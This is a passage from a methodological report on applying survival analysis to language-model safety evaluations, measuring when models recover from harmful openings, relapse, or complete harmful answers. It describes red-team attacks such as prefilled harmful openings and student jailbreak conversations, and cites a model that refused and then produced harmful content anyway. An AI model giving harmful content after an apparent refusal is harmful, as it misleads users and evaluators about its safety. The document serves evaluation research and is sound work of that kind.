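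On the other hand, the reduced-sample estimate is exactly unbiased even in tiny samples, which matters if an evaluator wants to average results over requests. Kaplan and Meier warn that averaging many of their own estimates tends to give a biased result when each comes from very few cases. In the extreme case of one run per estimate, a run that reaches its cutoff before token *t* has no estimate at *t*, so the average covers only the other runs, as in the calculation that gave 62.5% for the ten runs. When each request has only a few runs and the windows are unequal, computing one curve from all the runs is safer than averaging a separate curve for each request.

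### A comparison on real conversations

Nagpal's simulation, in which the event is the end of a chatbot's reply, shows how much the choice of method can matter. Nagpal took complete conversations from a public dataset, treated the last reply as the text to measure and everything before it as the prompt, and limited the two together to 512 tokens. A reply to a 400-token prompt could therefore be at most 112 tokens long. Because the full replies were available, Nagpal could compare each estimate with the true share of replies under 256 tokens, which was 49.1%.

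| Method | Estimate, training split | Error | Estimate, test split | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan-Meier | 48.0% | 0.011 | 46.6% | 0.025 |
| Cut-off lengths counted as complete | 52.7% | 0.036 | 59.8% | 0.107 |
| Cut-off replies dropped | 60.1% | 0.110 | 65.3% | 0.162 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate was the closest in both parts of the dataset, though slightly too low in each. Nagpal doesn't report intervals, so the error may be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that prompt length is related to reply length, which would violate the method's requirement that cutoffs be independent of the outcome.

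Dropping unfinished runs should bias studies of recovery in the same direction. Counting cut-off lengths as complete has no real counterpart in these studies, because it would mean treating a run as recovered when the software stopped it. Nagpal didn't test the opposite mistake of treating unfinished runs as if they would never recover.

### Smoothing the hazard

The recovery curve shows how many runs have recovered so far, while the hazard shows how likely the remaining runs are to recover next. A token-by-token estimate of the hazard is too jagged to be of much use. In the ten-run example, it is zero at 196 of the 200 tokens and 10%, 22%, 17% and 25% at the other four, which is not good evidence that a particular token, such as token 150, is special. The problem is milder in a large study, but 5,000 recoveries spread over 256 tokens still average only about 20 per token, and chance alone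 will typically move each count by four or five.

The usual remedy is to group tokens into intervals and assume the hazard is constant within each one. Each token generated by a run that has not yet recovered is one opportunity to recover, so the estimated hazard is the number of recoveries in the interval divided by the number of opportunities. Kaplan and Meier describe an estimate of this kind, and *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute it with ordinary regression software. Each case gets one row per interval, which records how long the case was observed in that interval and whether the event occurred.

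With intervals of 50 tokens, the ten runs give these estimates:

| Tokens | Recoveries | Tokens generated by unrecovered runs | Hazard per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3 | 450 | 0.67% |
| 51–100 | 1 | 300 | 0.33% |
| 101–150 | 1 | 200 | 0.50% |
| 151–200 | 0 | 150 | 0% |

Seven runs enter the second interval. One stops at token 60 and contributes 10 tokens, one recovers at token 90 and contributes 40, and the other five contribute 50 each, for a total of 300. Multiplying out the grouped hazards gives an unrecovered share of 0.47 at token 200, slightly above the Kaplan-Meier value of 0.44. Grouping is therefore better for showing how the hazard changes than for replacing the recovery curve.

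A cruder version counts only the runs that enter each interval and the recoveries within it, so it needs a rule for runs that stop partway through an interval. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks*, move such cases back to the end of the previous interval, so they don't count in the interval where they stopped. An older approximation that Kaplan and Meier discuss counts each as half a case. Evaluators who know the exact token at which each run stopped don't need either rule.

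Wide intervals can hide a real change in the hazard, and narrow ones make the estimate noisy again. Kvamme and Borgan compared grids of 5 to 250 points on simulated datasets of 3,000 to 50,000 cases, and coarser grids worked better for the smaller datasets. They trained neural networks to predict a separate curve for each case, so their best grid sizes don't apply to a single hazard for all runs, but the trade-off is the same.

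They also compared equal intervals with intervals chosen so that the Kaplan-Meier curve falls by the same amount in each. The second method makes intervals short where events are frequent and long where they are rare, and it performed slightly better. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) calls this method common. It makes sense for recovery if most recoveries come early, because equal intervals would put many of them into the first one or two intervals.

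For the ten runs, this method would place the boundary between two intervals at token 40. The hazard is 0.79% per token up to that point and 0.28% afterwards, so recovery looks almost three times as likely per token early on. But this comparison is based on only three recoveries in the first interval and two in the second. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the early hazard to the later one runs from about one half to 17, so the hazard could also be constant or even rise.

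Jiang and colleagues avoid sudden jumps between intervals by fitting a continuous curve to the logarithm of the hazard. The curve can bend at 18 points, most of them near the start, but the fitting penalises each change of slope so that the curve bends only where the data support it. In all ten model configurations they tested, the hazard of finishing with a correct answer rose early and then declined. They point out that the peak isn't necessarily the best place to stop, because correct answers continue to accumulate after it.

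The overall hazard can decline over time even when each run's hazard stays constant, because the runs most likely to recover tend to do so first. Suppose that half of the runs come from requests with a constant hazard of 2% per token and half from requests with a constant hazard of 0.1%. The overall hazard starts at 1.05%. By token 100, most runs in the first group have recovered, and the hazard among the remaining runs has fallen to 0.34%. A declining hazard therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a run becomes less likely to recover the longer it goes on. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by including features of each question in their model. An evaluator who samples several runs per request can also use some of them to separate requests that tend to produce early recoveries from those that don't, then use the other runs to estimate each group's hazard.

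## Which endings are censored, and which mean the model never recovered?

The ten runs that illustrated the Kaplan-Meier estimate all either recovered or reached a cutoff. Real runs can end in other ways, and an evaluator has to decide how to code each ending before estimating a curve. Harmful completion is the most important case. Coding it as censored, rather than as never recovered, raises the estimated recovery rate without any change in the model's responses.

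A useful test is whether the run could still have recovered if generation had continued. Alligon and colleagues make this distinction for patients, for whom the event of interest may still happen unrecorded after censoring but cannot happen after a competing event. A run that the software cut off at token 100 is censored because it might have recovered at token 110, whereas a run in which the model finished its harmful answer at token 100 never recovered.

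### Coding each ending

| How the run ends | Code | Time to record |
|---|---|---|
| The model recovers | Recovery | Token at which it recovers |
| The model finishes without recovering | Harmful completion, a competing event | Last token |
| The run reaches the generation cap | Censored | Last token |
| The context window is full | Censored | Last token |
| An outside filter stops the run | A separate competing event | Last token |
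| The text repeats until the cap | Censored, with a note | Last token |
| A technical error interrupts the run | Censored, unless the evaluator can resume it | Last saved token |

Once a run recovers, it counts as recovered whatever happens afterwards. If it recovers at token 40 and reaches the cap at token 200, its recovery time is still 40 tokens.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, including the prompt, that a model can process at once. A run that fills it could have continued with more room, so it is censored, like a run that reaches the cap. But longer prompts and openings leave less room for the response, which can bias the estimate.

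Some systems run a separate safety classifier that can stop a response, and these stops are easy to miscode as recoveries. Anthropic's software labels such a stop "refusal" and labels a response that the model ends itself "end_turn", even if the whole response is an apology. An evaluator who counted every "refusal" as a recovery would credit the model for stops made by the classifier. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records these stops as "content_filter", according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. The guide also describes an option that retries a declined request on another Claude model. This option should be off in a recovery test, since safe text from a second model doesn't show that the first one recovered.

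A run stopped by a content filter shouldn't count as ordinary censoring. The filter stops runs because of their content, and those runs may be the least likely to recover. Evaluators who want to study the model alone should switch the filter off if they can. Otherwise, they should report filter stops separately from harmful completions, because the user didn't receive the full answer.

Language models also sometimes get stuck repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes severe looping as having returned with reasoning models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), Qwen3-4B looped in none of its responses to prose prompts but in 21% of those to prompts for structured output. With ordinary random sampling, a model always has some chance of leaving a loop, but that chance can be so small that the model keeps repeating until it reaches the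 token limit.

A looping run that reaches the cap is therefore censored in principle, although it is much less likely to recover than other unfinished runs. This difference in likelihood doesn't affect the curve up to the cap if every run has the same window, but it matters if the evaluator stops loops early to save money. Coding a loop as censored when it is stopped would assume it was as likely to recover as the runs still going. It is more accurate to count it as unrecovered until the end of its planned window.

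Technical errors, such as server failures, are usually unrelated to the text. The evaluator can resume the run from the last saved token or censor it there. If no text was saved, the evaluator can replace the run with a new one, but only if failures don't depend on what the model was writing. If requests time out because responses are long, for example, replacing each failed run until one succeeds overrepresents short responses in the sample.

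### The same cap can censor models differently

It helps to record how each run ended before judging its content. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) did this for 2,550 answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models to mathematics and science questions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen answers in mathematics stopped before giving a final answer, compared with 5 of the 300 DeepSeek answers. None of the science answers were cut off.

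When the DeepSeek models answered the same questions again with a limit of 8,192 tokens, they finished every answer. Of the five that the shorter limit had cut off, three were now right and two were wrong. An ordinary accuracy score would have counted all five as wrong at the shorter limit.

Rechecking changed which answers counted as correct, but not how many were cut off. By automatic scoring, DeepSeek was 7.9 percentage points behind Qwen in mathematics at 2,048 tokens. After three judge models rechecked some of the answers marked wrong, it was 6.9 points ahead. Part of this reversal comes from uneven checking, since the judges rechecked 70 DeepSeek answers but only 24 Qwen answers. Similarly, in a recovery test, software can record whether the model or the cap ended a run, but a judge has to decide whether the model had recovered by then.

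### Recoding the ten runs

Suppose the two runs that stopped at tokens 60 and 100 were harmful completions. Five runs still recover, at tokens 20, 40, 40, 90 and 150, and three have not recovered when their windows end at token 200.

The *cumulative incidence* of recovery is the probability of having recovered by a given token when harmful completion is also possible. The standard estimate, named after the statisticians Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen, is a sum over the tokens at which runs recover:

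*F̂*(*t*) = Σ *Ŝ*(*tᵢ* − 1) × *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*

As before, *dᵢ* is the number of recoveries and *nᵢ* the number of runs still going. *Ŝ* is now the estimated share of runs that have neither recovered nor completed, so both kinds of event reduce it. Replacing recoveries with harmful completions in the same sum gives the cumulative incidence of harmful completion.

| Token | Runs still going | Event | Amount added | Recovered | Completed harmfully | Still going |
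|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 recovery | 1.0 × 1/10 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 40 | 9 | 2 recoveries | 0.9 × 2/9 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 60 | 7 | 1 completion | 0.7 × 1/7 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 90 | 6 | 1 recovery | 0.6 × 1/6 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 5 | 1 completion | 0.5 × 1/5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 150 | 4 | 1 recovery | 0.4 × 1/4 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

By token 200, 50% of the runs have recovered, 20% have completed harmfully and 30% are unfinished. Since no run was cut off before token 200, simple counting gives the same answer as the formula, and 50% is also the fixed-cutoff rate. The formula is needed when some runs are cut off early. If the run that stopped at token 60 completed harmfully but the one that stopped at token 100 had reached a cap, the estimates would be 52.5% recovered, 10% completed harmfully and 37.5% unfinished.

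Coding both completions as censored gives the Kaplan-Meier figure of 56% again. The additional 6 points are recoveries that nobody observed. The calculation assigns the run that ended at token 60 a 37.5% chance of recovering by token 200, the same as the runs that continued, and the run that ended at token 100 a 25% chance. Together these add 0.625 of a recovery, or 6.25% of the ten runs.

The 56% is thus an estimate of what would happen if the model never finished a harmful answer. It assumes that the runs that did finish would otherwise have recovered as often as the runs that kept going, which may well be false. A model about to write the last line of a harmful answer could be less likely to recover than one halfway through, or more likely if it tends to end with a warning.

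Researchers usually can't create this hypothetical situation with patients, but an evaluator could create something like it with a language model by blocking the end-of-sequence token, which forces the model to keep writing. However, the result would describe text that the model doesn't normally produce, and the harmful answer would already be complete before the forced text began.

The same mistake can be just as large in medicine. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, followed 16,237 heart failure patients for five years after hospital admission. Treating deaths from other causes as censored gave a 43.0% risk of cardiovascular death, compared with a cumulative incidence of 36.8% when those deaths were treated as competing events. They advise particular care when competing events make up more than 10% of outcomes.

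They also point out that separate Kaplan-Meier estimates for each type of event add up to too high a total. Cumulative incidences always add up correctly. For the ten runs, the Kaplan-Meier estimates are 56% for recovery and 31% for harmful completion, or 88% in total before rounding, although only 70% of the runs had either event.

### Right, wrong and unfinished answers in mathematics

The closest published parallel is CRATER, a method that Jiang and colleagues introduced in November 2026 for answers to competition mathematics questions. It treats correct and incorrect completion as competing events. It records each response's length in tokens and a code: 1 for correct, 2 for incorrect, or 0 if the response reached the 4096-token cap. The three responses to the prime-factor question become (1478, 1), (3032, 2) and (4096, 0).

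Each type of completion has its own *cause-specific hazard*, the rate at which responses still unfinished at token *t* end in that way. With *h*₁ for correct completion and *h*₂ for incorrect completion, the probability that a response is still unfinished at token *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [*h*₁(*u*) + *h*₂(*u*)] d*u*)

CRATER treats the token count as continuous, which is why an integral replaces the product over tokens. The three responses contribute these factors to the likelihood, which measures how well a set of hazards fits the data:

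- correct at token 1,478: *h*₁(1,478) × *S*(1,478)
- incorrect at token 3,032: *h*₂(3,032) × *S*(3,032)
- unfinished at token 4,096: *S*(4,096)

The unfinished response counts as evidence that a response can run for 4,096 tokens without ending, and the method makes no guess about whether its answer would have been right. Jiang and colleagues choose the hazards that make the product over all responses as large as possible, subject to the penalty on sharp bends. The probability of a correct answer by token *t* is then

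*F*₁(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *S*(*u*) *h*₁(*u*) d*u*

which is the continuous version of the sum for the ten runs. An analogous formula gives *F*₂, and *F*₁ + *F*₂ + *S* = 1 at every token.

They applied this to 278,700 responses, ten from each of ten model configurations to each of 2,787 questions. Only 3.4% reached the cap, but the share varied widely between models. These are the outcomes for four of them on the questions held back for evaluation:

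| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% |

Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B have almost the same success rate but fail differently. Most of Qwen3 14B's failures are wrong answers, which more tokens would not fix. Most of Qwen3.5 9B's failures are generations cut off at the token cap, so a higher cap could raise its score by as much as 9.7 points.

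For both Qwen2.5 models, the fitted hazard of a wrong answer also peaks later than that of a correct one. For some models, the wrong-answer hazard eventually becomes larger than the correct-answer hazard, so a response that is still unfinished by then is more likely to end wrongly than correctly in the next stretch of text. Allowing the hazards to change with the token count reduced prediction error on new questions by 3.0%, and including information about the question reduced it by 6.4%.

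Jiang and colleagues then used the predictions to choose a model and a token limit for each question. This cost 53% less than always using the strongest model, and accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.4%. The prices were hypothetical, and most choices kept the full 4,096-token limit, so the saving is little evidence of the value of choosing shorter limits.

CRATER's predictions can also be used to estimate how often at least one of ten attempts will be correct. With a limit of 512 tokens, the simplest calculation gave 90%, but the observed figure was 51%. The estimate was too high because it underestimated how much questions differ in difficulty. On a hard question, all ten attempts tend to fail together. Adjusting for this brought the prediction to 52%. Ten runs from the same harmful request could also tend to recover, or fail to recover, together.

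The event codes and likelihood apply directly to safe recovery, with recovery as event 1 and harmful completion as event 2. The length of the opening and features of the request could replace the question features. The data are harder to collect because a judge has to find each recovery in the text, whereas software can check a mathematics answer against a reference solution. Hazards estimated on mathematics don't apply to safe recovery, because a model that reaches correct answers early in mathematics might recover late from harmful openings.

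### Two kinds of hazard

At token 150 in the recoded example, four runs are still going and one of them recovers, so the cause-specific hazard of recovery is 1/4. Coding harmful completions as censored gives the same hazard, because those runs leave the count of ongoing runs either way. The error comes only when someone converts this hazard into a recovery rate without also using the hazard of harmful completion.

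Alternatively, we can keep the two completed runs in the count even though they can no longer recover. The hazard at token 150 is then 1/6. This is the *subdistribution hazard*, the basis of a widely used regression model by the statisticians Jason Fine and Robert Gray. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* explains that a subject who has had the competing event stays in the count forever, as if the time to the main event were infinite. With this hazard, the Kaplan-Meier product gives the right recovery rate by itself. For the ten runs, the unrecovered share is 9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7 × 5/6, or 50%.

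The two hazards can lead to different conclusions about the same factor. Among the heart failure patients, cancer made almost no difference to the cause-specific hazard of cardiac death (a ratio of 0.96), but it reduced the subdistribution hazard (0.82). This reduction occurred because cancer raised the hazard of death from other causes by 85%, so fewer patients lived long enough to die of heart disease.

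Something similar could happen with recovery. Suppose that at every token, a model has a 0.5% chance of recovering and a 0.5% chance of finishing its harmful answer. Half of its runs will recover. If a change to the model shortens its answers by raising the chance of finishing to 1.5%, only a quarter will recover, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25. The model is still as likely to recover at any given token, but it has fewer tokens in which to do so.

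The cause-specific hazard is better for studying what makes a model turn back while it is still writing, and the Fine-Gray model is better for predicting how many runs recover. Austin and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of hazard for every type of event, which would let readers spot a case like the concise model.

### When the window depends on the run

Both the Kaplan-Meier and the Aalen-Johansen estimates require *independent censoring*, which means that runs cut off at any token must have the same prospects as those still being observed. A cap on new tokens meets this requirement because it is the same for every run. A cap on total length may violate it, because a longer opening leaves fewer tokens in which to observe recovery and may also affect how quickly the model recovers.

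This example again uses a total limit of 300 tokens. Half of the runs have 50-token openings, and the other half have 250-token openings, which leave only 50 tokens for recovery. The chance of recovering is 1% per token after a short opening and 0.2% after a long one, and, for simplicity, no run completes its harmful answer. If every run had 250 tokens to recover, 92% would recover after short openings and 39% after long ones, or 66% overall. But beyond 50 tokens after the opening, the evaluator sees only runs with short openings, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate applies their higher hazard to the long-opening runs too. With a large sample, it therefore puts overall recovery within 250 tokens at 90%.

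More runs would make the 90% estimate more precise but not more accurate. If long openings sped up recovery, the estimate would be too low instead. Censoring can also depend on the outcome when a person decides when to stop, for example when users end a conversation because the attack has succeeded.

The simplest remedy is to give every run the same number of new tokens. In the example, runs with long openings would need a total limit of 500. If that takes too much compute, the evaluator can estimate a separate curve for each length of opening and average them. All runs within a group have the same window, so this removes the bias. But the overall curve would have to stop at 50 new tokens, because no run with a long opening goes further.

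Weighting also works if some of the runs with long openings get a longer window. As *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains, the method gives zero weight to runs that drop out before the token of interest and more weight to the others to compensate. Suppose that, before generating 100 runs with long openings, the evaluator randomly picks a third for a 250-token window. Ten of the 100 recover within 50 tokens. Of the other 90, 30 continue to token 250, and 10 of those recover. Each of the 30 represents three runs, so the estimated recovery rate is 10 + 3 × 10 = 40 out of 100, close to the true 39%. Weighting would be impossible under the original 300-token limit because runs with long openings had no chance of a longer window.

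Medical researchers have to estimate these weights from data on who drops out. A language model evaluator sets the windows and so knows the weights exactly. Davidov and colleagues point this out for their own measure, the number of responses before an unsafe one. Their budget for each prompt can depend on the prompt but not on the responses, so they fix it before sampling begins. They also cap the weights, since a few heavily weighted cases make the estimate erratic.

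No test on the recorded times can show whether censoring was independent. Tsiatis (1975) proved this for competing causes of death in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, and the result also applies when one of the "causes" is a cutoff. For any pattern of observed times and endings, some model with independent causes fits perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence of independence. In an example with two related diseases, the true probability of surviving to age 10 with only the first disease present is 37%, but assuming independence would give 14%, even with perfect data.

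For harmful completions, cumulative incidence avoids this problem because it doesn't involve estimating what would have happened without the competing event. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* makes the same point about medical outcomes. When a run is cut off, however, the evaluator does want to know what would have happened next, and can find out by resuming a random sample of the cut-off runs and comparing how often they recover with the runs that had longer windows from the start.

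## What counts as a recovery, and how well can its moment be located?

The estimates so far assume that a model recovers at an identifiable token. Real responses are often less clear, because a model may apologise, carry on with the harmful content and apologise again. An evaluator therefore has to choose which event counts as recovery, then find it in the text with a judge that makes mistakes.

### Four ways to stop the clock

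In another run, the model meant to keep the surprise party secret writes 160 tokens after the opening and then ends its response.

| Tokens | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | Names the restaurant |
| 21–35 | Remarks that the pasta there is good |
| 36–60 | Lists the guests |
| 61–75 | Apologises and says it can't discuss Saturday |
| 76–90 | Gives the time the guests will arrive |
| 91–160 | Declines to say more and changes the subject |

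Four reasonable definitions of recovery give four different times for this one response.

| Stopping event | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| First safe sentence | 21 |
| First refusal phrase | 61 |
| End of the last harmful sentence | 90 |
| Safe text held for 50 tokens | 140 |

The first safe sentence is a poor marker of recovery because harmful answers contain many harmless sentences. A refusal phrase is better evidence, but a model can refuse and then comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, trained a coding model on harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, the response began with a refusal and went on to harmful content. This happened even in 22 of the 32 cases where the model had put the probability of opening with a refusal above 90%. The model had been deliberately damaged by its training, so the rate may be much lower in others.

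The end of the last harmful sentence is closest to what most people mean by recovery, but nobody can identify it until the response is over. If the software had cut the run off at token 70, just before the model gave away the arrival time, the run would have appeared to recover at token 60.

Requiring the safe text to last avoids this problem, because the evaluator knows at token 140 that the condition holds, whatever comes next. The required length is a judgment call. With 15 tokens instead of 50, the remark about pasta would count as a recovery at token 35. The rule also needs an exception so that a model that apologises in 20 tokens and then ends its response counts as recovered.

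Evaluators who would rather report when the safe text began can backdate the recovery to token 90. They then need to generate 50 tokens beyond the last point on their curve, or they will miss recoveries that begin shortly before that point.

### Warnings that come too late

The hard case is a warning added after the harmful content is complete. Suppose the model gives away the entire plan by token 90, then spends the next 70 tokens explaining that surprise parties should stay secret. This run also satisfies the 50-token rule at token 140, although the model has withheld nothing.

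To separate these two runs, the judge has to decide whether the harmful answer was already complete when the model changed course, because no rule about the later text can distinguish them. Xu and colleagues asked this stricter question in C2-Eval. If the answer was complete, the warning is not a recovery and the run is a harmful completion. But some answers have no clear point of completion. A list of ten methods may be usable after the first one, so evaluators need to state how much content counts as a complete answer.

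An overall safety verdict doesn't settle whether a model recovered either. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (*Style Over Substance*, 2026) added fixed sentences to 300 harmful replies and checked whether eight automatic judges changed their verdicts. A moralising paragraph at the end never turned a correct "unsafe" verdict into "safe". That is reassuring for ordinary safety scores, but the same judge might well also call a response unsafe if the model revealed one detail and then stopped. The verdict covers the whole text, so it doesn't show how much the model held back.

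Refusals placed before the harmful text were more of a problem. A sentence such as "I can't help with that" changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and grade only usable harmful content, its figure fell to 1.7%. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests whether apologies sway judges in a similar way, because models commonly apologise when they refuse.

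To keep the warning's wording from influencing the verdict, researchers can show the judge only the request and the text before the warning, and ask whether that text already answers the request.

### Relapse

A model that has recovered can also return to harmful content. The best available data on this come from *Learning from Mistakes*, the study of students attacking an Italian chat model, and are measured in conversation turns rather than tokens. Sorokoletova and colleagues call a recovery *absolute* if the model stays safe until the conversation ends and *temporary* if another unsafe response follows. In one of their examples, the model responds unsafely from the first turn, recovers four turns later, relapses on the next turn and recovers again on the turn after that.

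They analysed 597 conversations, using two sizes of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges.

| | Smaller judge (1B) | Larger judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe response | 202 | 193 |
| Of these, with at least one recovery | 87 (43%) | 66 (34%) |
| With more than one recovery | 19 | 5 |
| Average unsafe spell before a recovery | 1.63 turns | 2.14 turns |
| Average safe spell after a recovery | 3.69 turns | 2.34 turns |

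The average lengths of unsafe spells cover only conversations that recovered, which leaves out 127 of 193 under the larger judge. A Kaplan-Meier estimate would include the missing conversations, but it assumes they were as likely to recover later as those that continued. Students usually moved on after a successful attack, so this assumption of independent censoring fails, and the estimate would probably make recovery look too likely. Sorokoletova and colleagues plan to encourage longer conversations, which would address the early stopping that causes this bias.

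The safe spells have a similar problem, because they can end with a relapse or with the end of the conversation. A short conversation also gives the model few chances to relapse, so its recovery is more likely to count as absolute. A safe reply is weaker evidence of recovery if the user has stopped attacking. Sorokoletova and colleagues therefore distinguish recoveries that follow a harmless message from those that follow another harmful one.

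### A model with three states

The usual recovery curve stops following a run at its first recovery. To study relapse, we need a *multi-state model*, which follows each run as it moves between states. Three are enough here: harmful, safe and ended. At each token, a run in the harmful state can recover with probability *r* or end with probability *c*. A run in the safe state can relapse with probability *l* or end with probability *e*. If *H*(*t*) and *G*(*t*) are the shares of runs in the harmful and safe states after token *t*, then

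*H*(*t*) = *H*(*t* − 1) × (1 − *r* − *c*) + *G*(*t* − 1) × *l*

*G*(*t*) = *G*(*t* − 1) × (1 − *l* − *e*) + *H*(*t* − 1) × *r*

All four probabilities can change with the token count. The evaluator estimates each one as before, by dividing the number of runs that make a given move at a token by the number that could have made it. A run that reaches the cap contributes to the estimates up to that point, whichever state it is in. This method is a more general form of the Aalen-Johansen estimate.

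If *r* is 1%, *c* is 0.5%, and *l* and *e* are each 2%, two thirds of runs recover at least once, since 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3. But each recovery has a 50% chance of lasting until the response ends, and some runs recover again after a relapse. The share of all runs that end in the safe state, *u*, therefore satisfies *u* = 2/3 × (1/2 + 1/2 × *u*), which gives *u* = 50%. The first-recovery rate of 67% is correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of responses that end safely.

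Relapse also adds harmful text. In this example, a run contains about 67 harmful tokens on average before its first recovery or harmful completion, and about 100 in total. An analysis that stopped at the first recovery would omit about a third of the harmful text.

The simplest version assumes that what happens next in a run depends only on its current state and the token count. This may be wrong if models tend to relapse within a sentence or two of apologising, so the probability of relapse should then also depend on how long the run has been safe.

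### Judge errors add up

The choice of judge considerably affected the results of *Learning from Mistakes*. Among the five harm categories with enough recoveries to compare, hateful content had the shortest average unsafe spell under the smaller judge (1.25 turns) and the longest under the larger one (2.63 turns).

The smaller judge agreed with human labels on 77% of conversations and the larger one on 70%. Human labels were based on whether the attack succeeded, while a judge's label was "unsafe" if it flagged any response in the conversation. These figures therefore don't give the judges' error rate on single responses, which is what matters for timing a recovery.

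The published percentages suggest that many of the recoveries may not be real. The smaller judge and the organisers agreed that a conversation was unsafe in only about 74 of the 202 cases. In the other 128 or so, the model may have briefly produced unsafe output during an attack that failed overall, or the judge may have wrongly flagged a safe response. If the judge then correctly passes the next response, the error looks like a fast recovery.

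Timing a recovery within a response carries a related risk, because an evaluator may ask the judge the same question many times. Suppose the judge reads the text so far after every 10 tokens and wrongly reports a recovery 2% of the time. Over 200 tokens, it makes 20 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false recovery in a run that never recovers is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

With a check after every token, the chance would be 98%. False positives also affect runs that really do recover. If the true recovery comes at token 150, the judge has already made 14 checks, and in 25% of runs at least one of them wrongly reports a recovery. These errors can only make the recorded time too early, because timing stops at the first positive verdict.

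Successive checks read almost the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent and the true totals may be lower, though they can still be large. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on responses revealed one sentence at a time. The classifiers wrongly flagged between 4% and 59% of safe responses at some point, depending on the classifier and the test set. On complete responses from one test set, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen scored 95% on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. When it checked the same set sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe responses. These classifiers were built to detect harm rather than recovery, but the errors accumulate in the same way.

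One remedy is to require two positive verdicts in a row, which would cut the 33% to less than 1% if the judge's 2% errors were independent. It helps much less when the judge repeats the same mistake. When Zhou and colleagues' judges scored the same unaltered reply three times, their verdicts differed on only 0.5% to 4.8% of replies. Taking the majority of three verdicts barely reduced the effect of an added refusal on GPT-4o-mini, from 19.9% to 18.2%.

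It is usually better to let the judge read the finished response once and mark where the recovery begins. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this approach on mathematics. Claude Opus 5.5 read complete solutions alongside a reference answer and marked the first wrong step. It chose the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and was within one step in 94. It reported an error in 3 of 100 correct solutions, which is a false alarm rate per solution, not per step. Recovery from a harmful start may be harder to locate because there is no reference answer.

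### Text judged at intervals

Checking less often reduces false alarms but makes the recovery time less exact. If the judge finds that a run has not recovered by token 64 but has by token 96, it recovered somewhere between tokens 65 and 96. Statisticians call such a time *interval-censored*. Right-censoring is the special case where the interval has no upper end.

Recording the recovery at token 96 makes it up to 31 tokens late, and about 16 on average if recoveries are evenly spread within the interval. A model judged every 128 tokens would then appear slower than the same model judged every 32. With *S*(*t*) again as the share not yet recovered, the correct contribution of this run to the likelihood is

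*S*(64) − *S*(96)

which is the probability of recovering in that interval. When every run has the same checkpoints and the same window, the evaluator can simply count the recoveries by each checkpoint. The resulting curve is sound at those points, but the data don't show its shape between them. If checks come at the end of each sentence, the intervals differ between runs, and the evaluator has to find the curve that makes all the observed intervals most likely.

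When a model recovers somewhere between two checks 32 tokens apart, an evaluator can return to the saved text and narrow the interval to one token with five more checks, each halving it. This reliably finds the first recovery only if the model changes from harmful to safe once within the interval. If it relapses and recovers again, the search may find the later recovery instead.

The point from which to time a recovery is also uncertain when a model writes its own harmful opening, and automatic detectors differ on where the harm begins. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators to mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Two detectors trained on token-by-token labels tended to intervene before the tokens the annotators had marked. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors that were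 almost equally accurate on one set of responses. One typically raised its first alarm 11% of the way through a response and the other 17%.

Training data with exact token-level labels are scarce. *From Judgment to Interference* labels the tokens of 29,000 prompt-response pairs, but it uses a heuristic, so the labels may be inexact. Garg and colleagues had no token-level labels and warn that their detector's alarm doesn't establish the exact token where harm begins. Marking the start of harm 20 tokens too early makes the measured recovery time 20 tokens too long.

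When an evaluator supplies the opening of a response, the token where the model takes over is known, but the opening itself may not be harmful. "Sure, here is how", for example, contains nothing dangerous yet. The evaluator could require a classifier to mark the supplied text as unsafe before measuring recovery time. Text in which the start and end of the harmful passage are already known would help measure how far a judge misplaces them. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes creating such text for training by inserting harmful passages into safe answers.

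### Recoveries marked in the text

Some models mark a recovery with a special token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a reset token after starting an unsafe response and then begin again. The software deletes everything before the token, so the user sees only the new response. For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the share of unsafe responses from 5.3% to 1.5%. The abstract gives 6.1% instead of 5.3%, but in the paper's results 6.1% is the rate for a Gemma model with resets.

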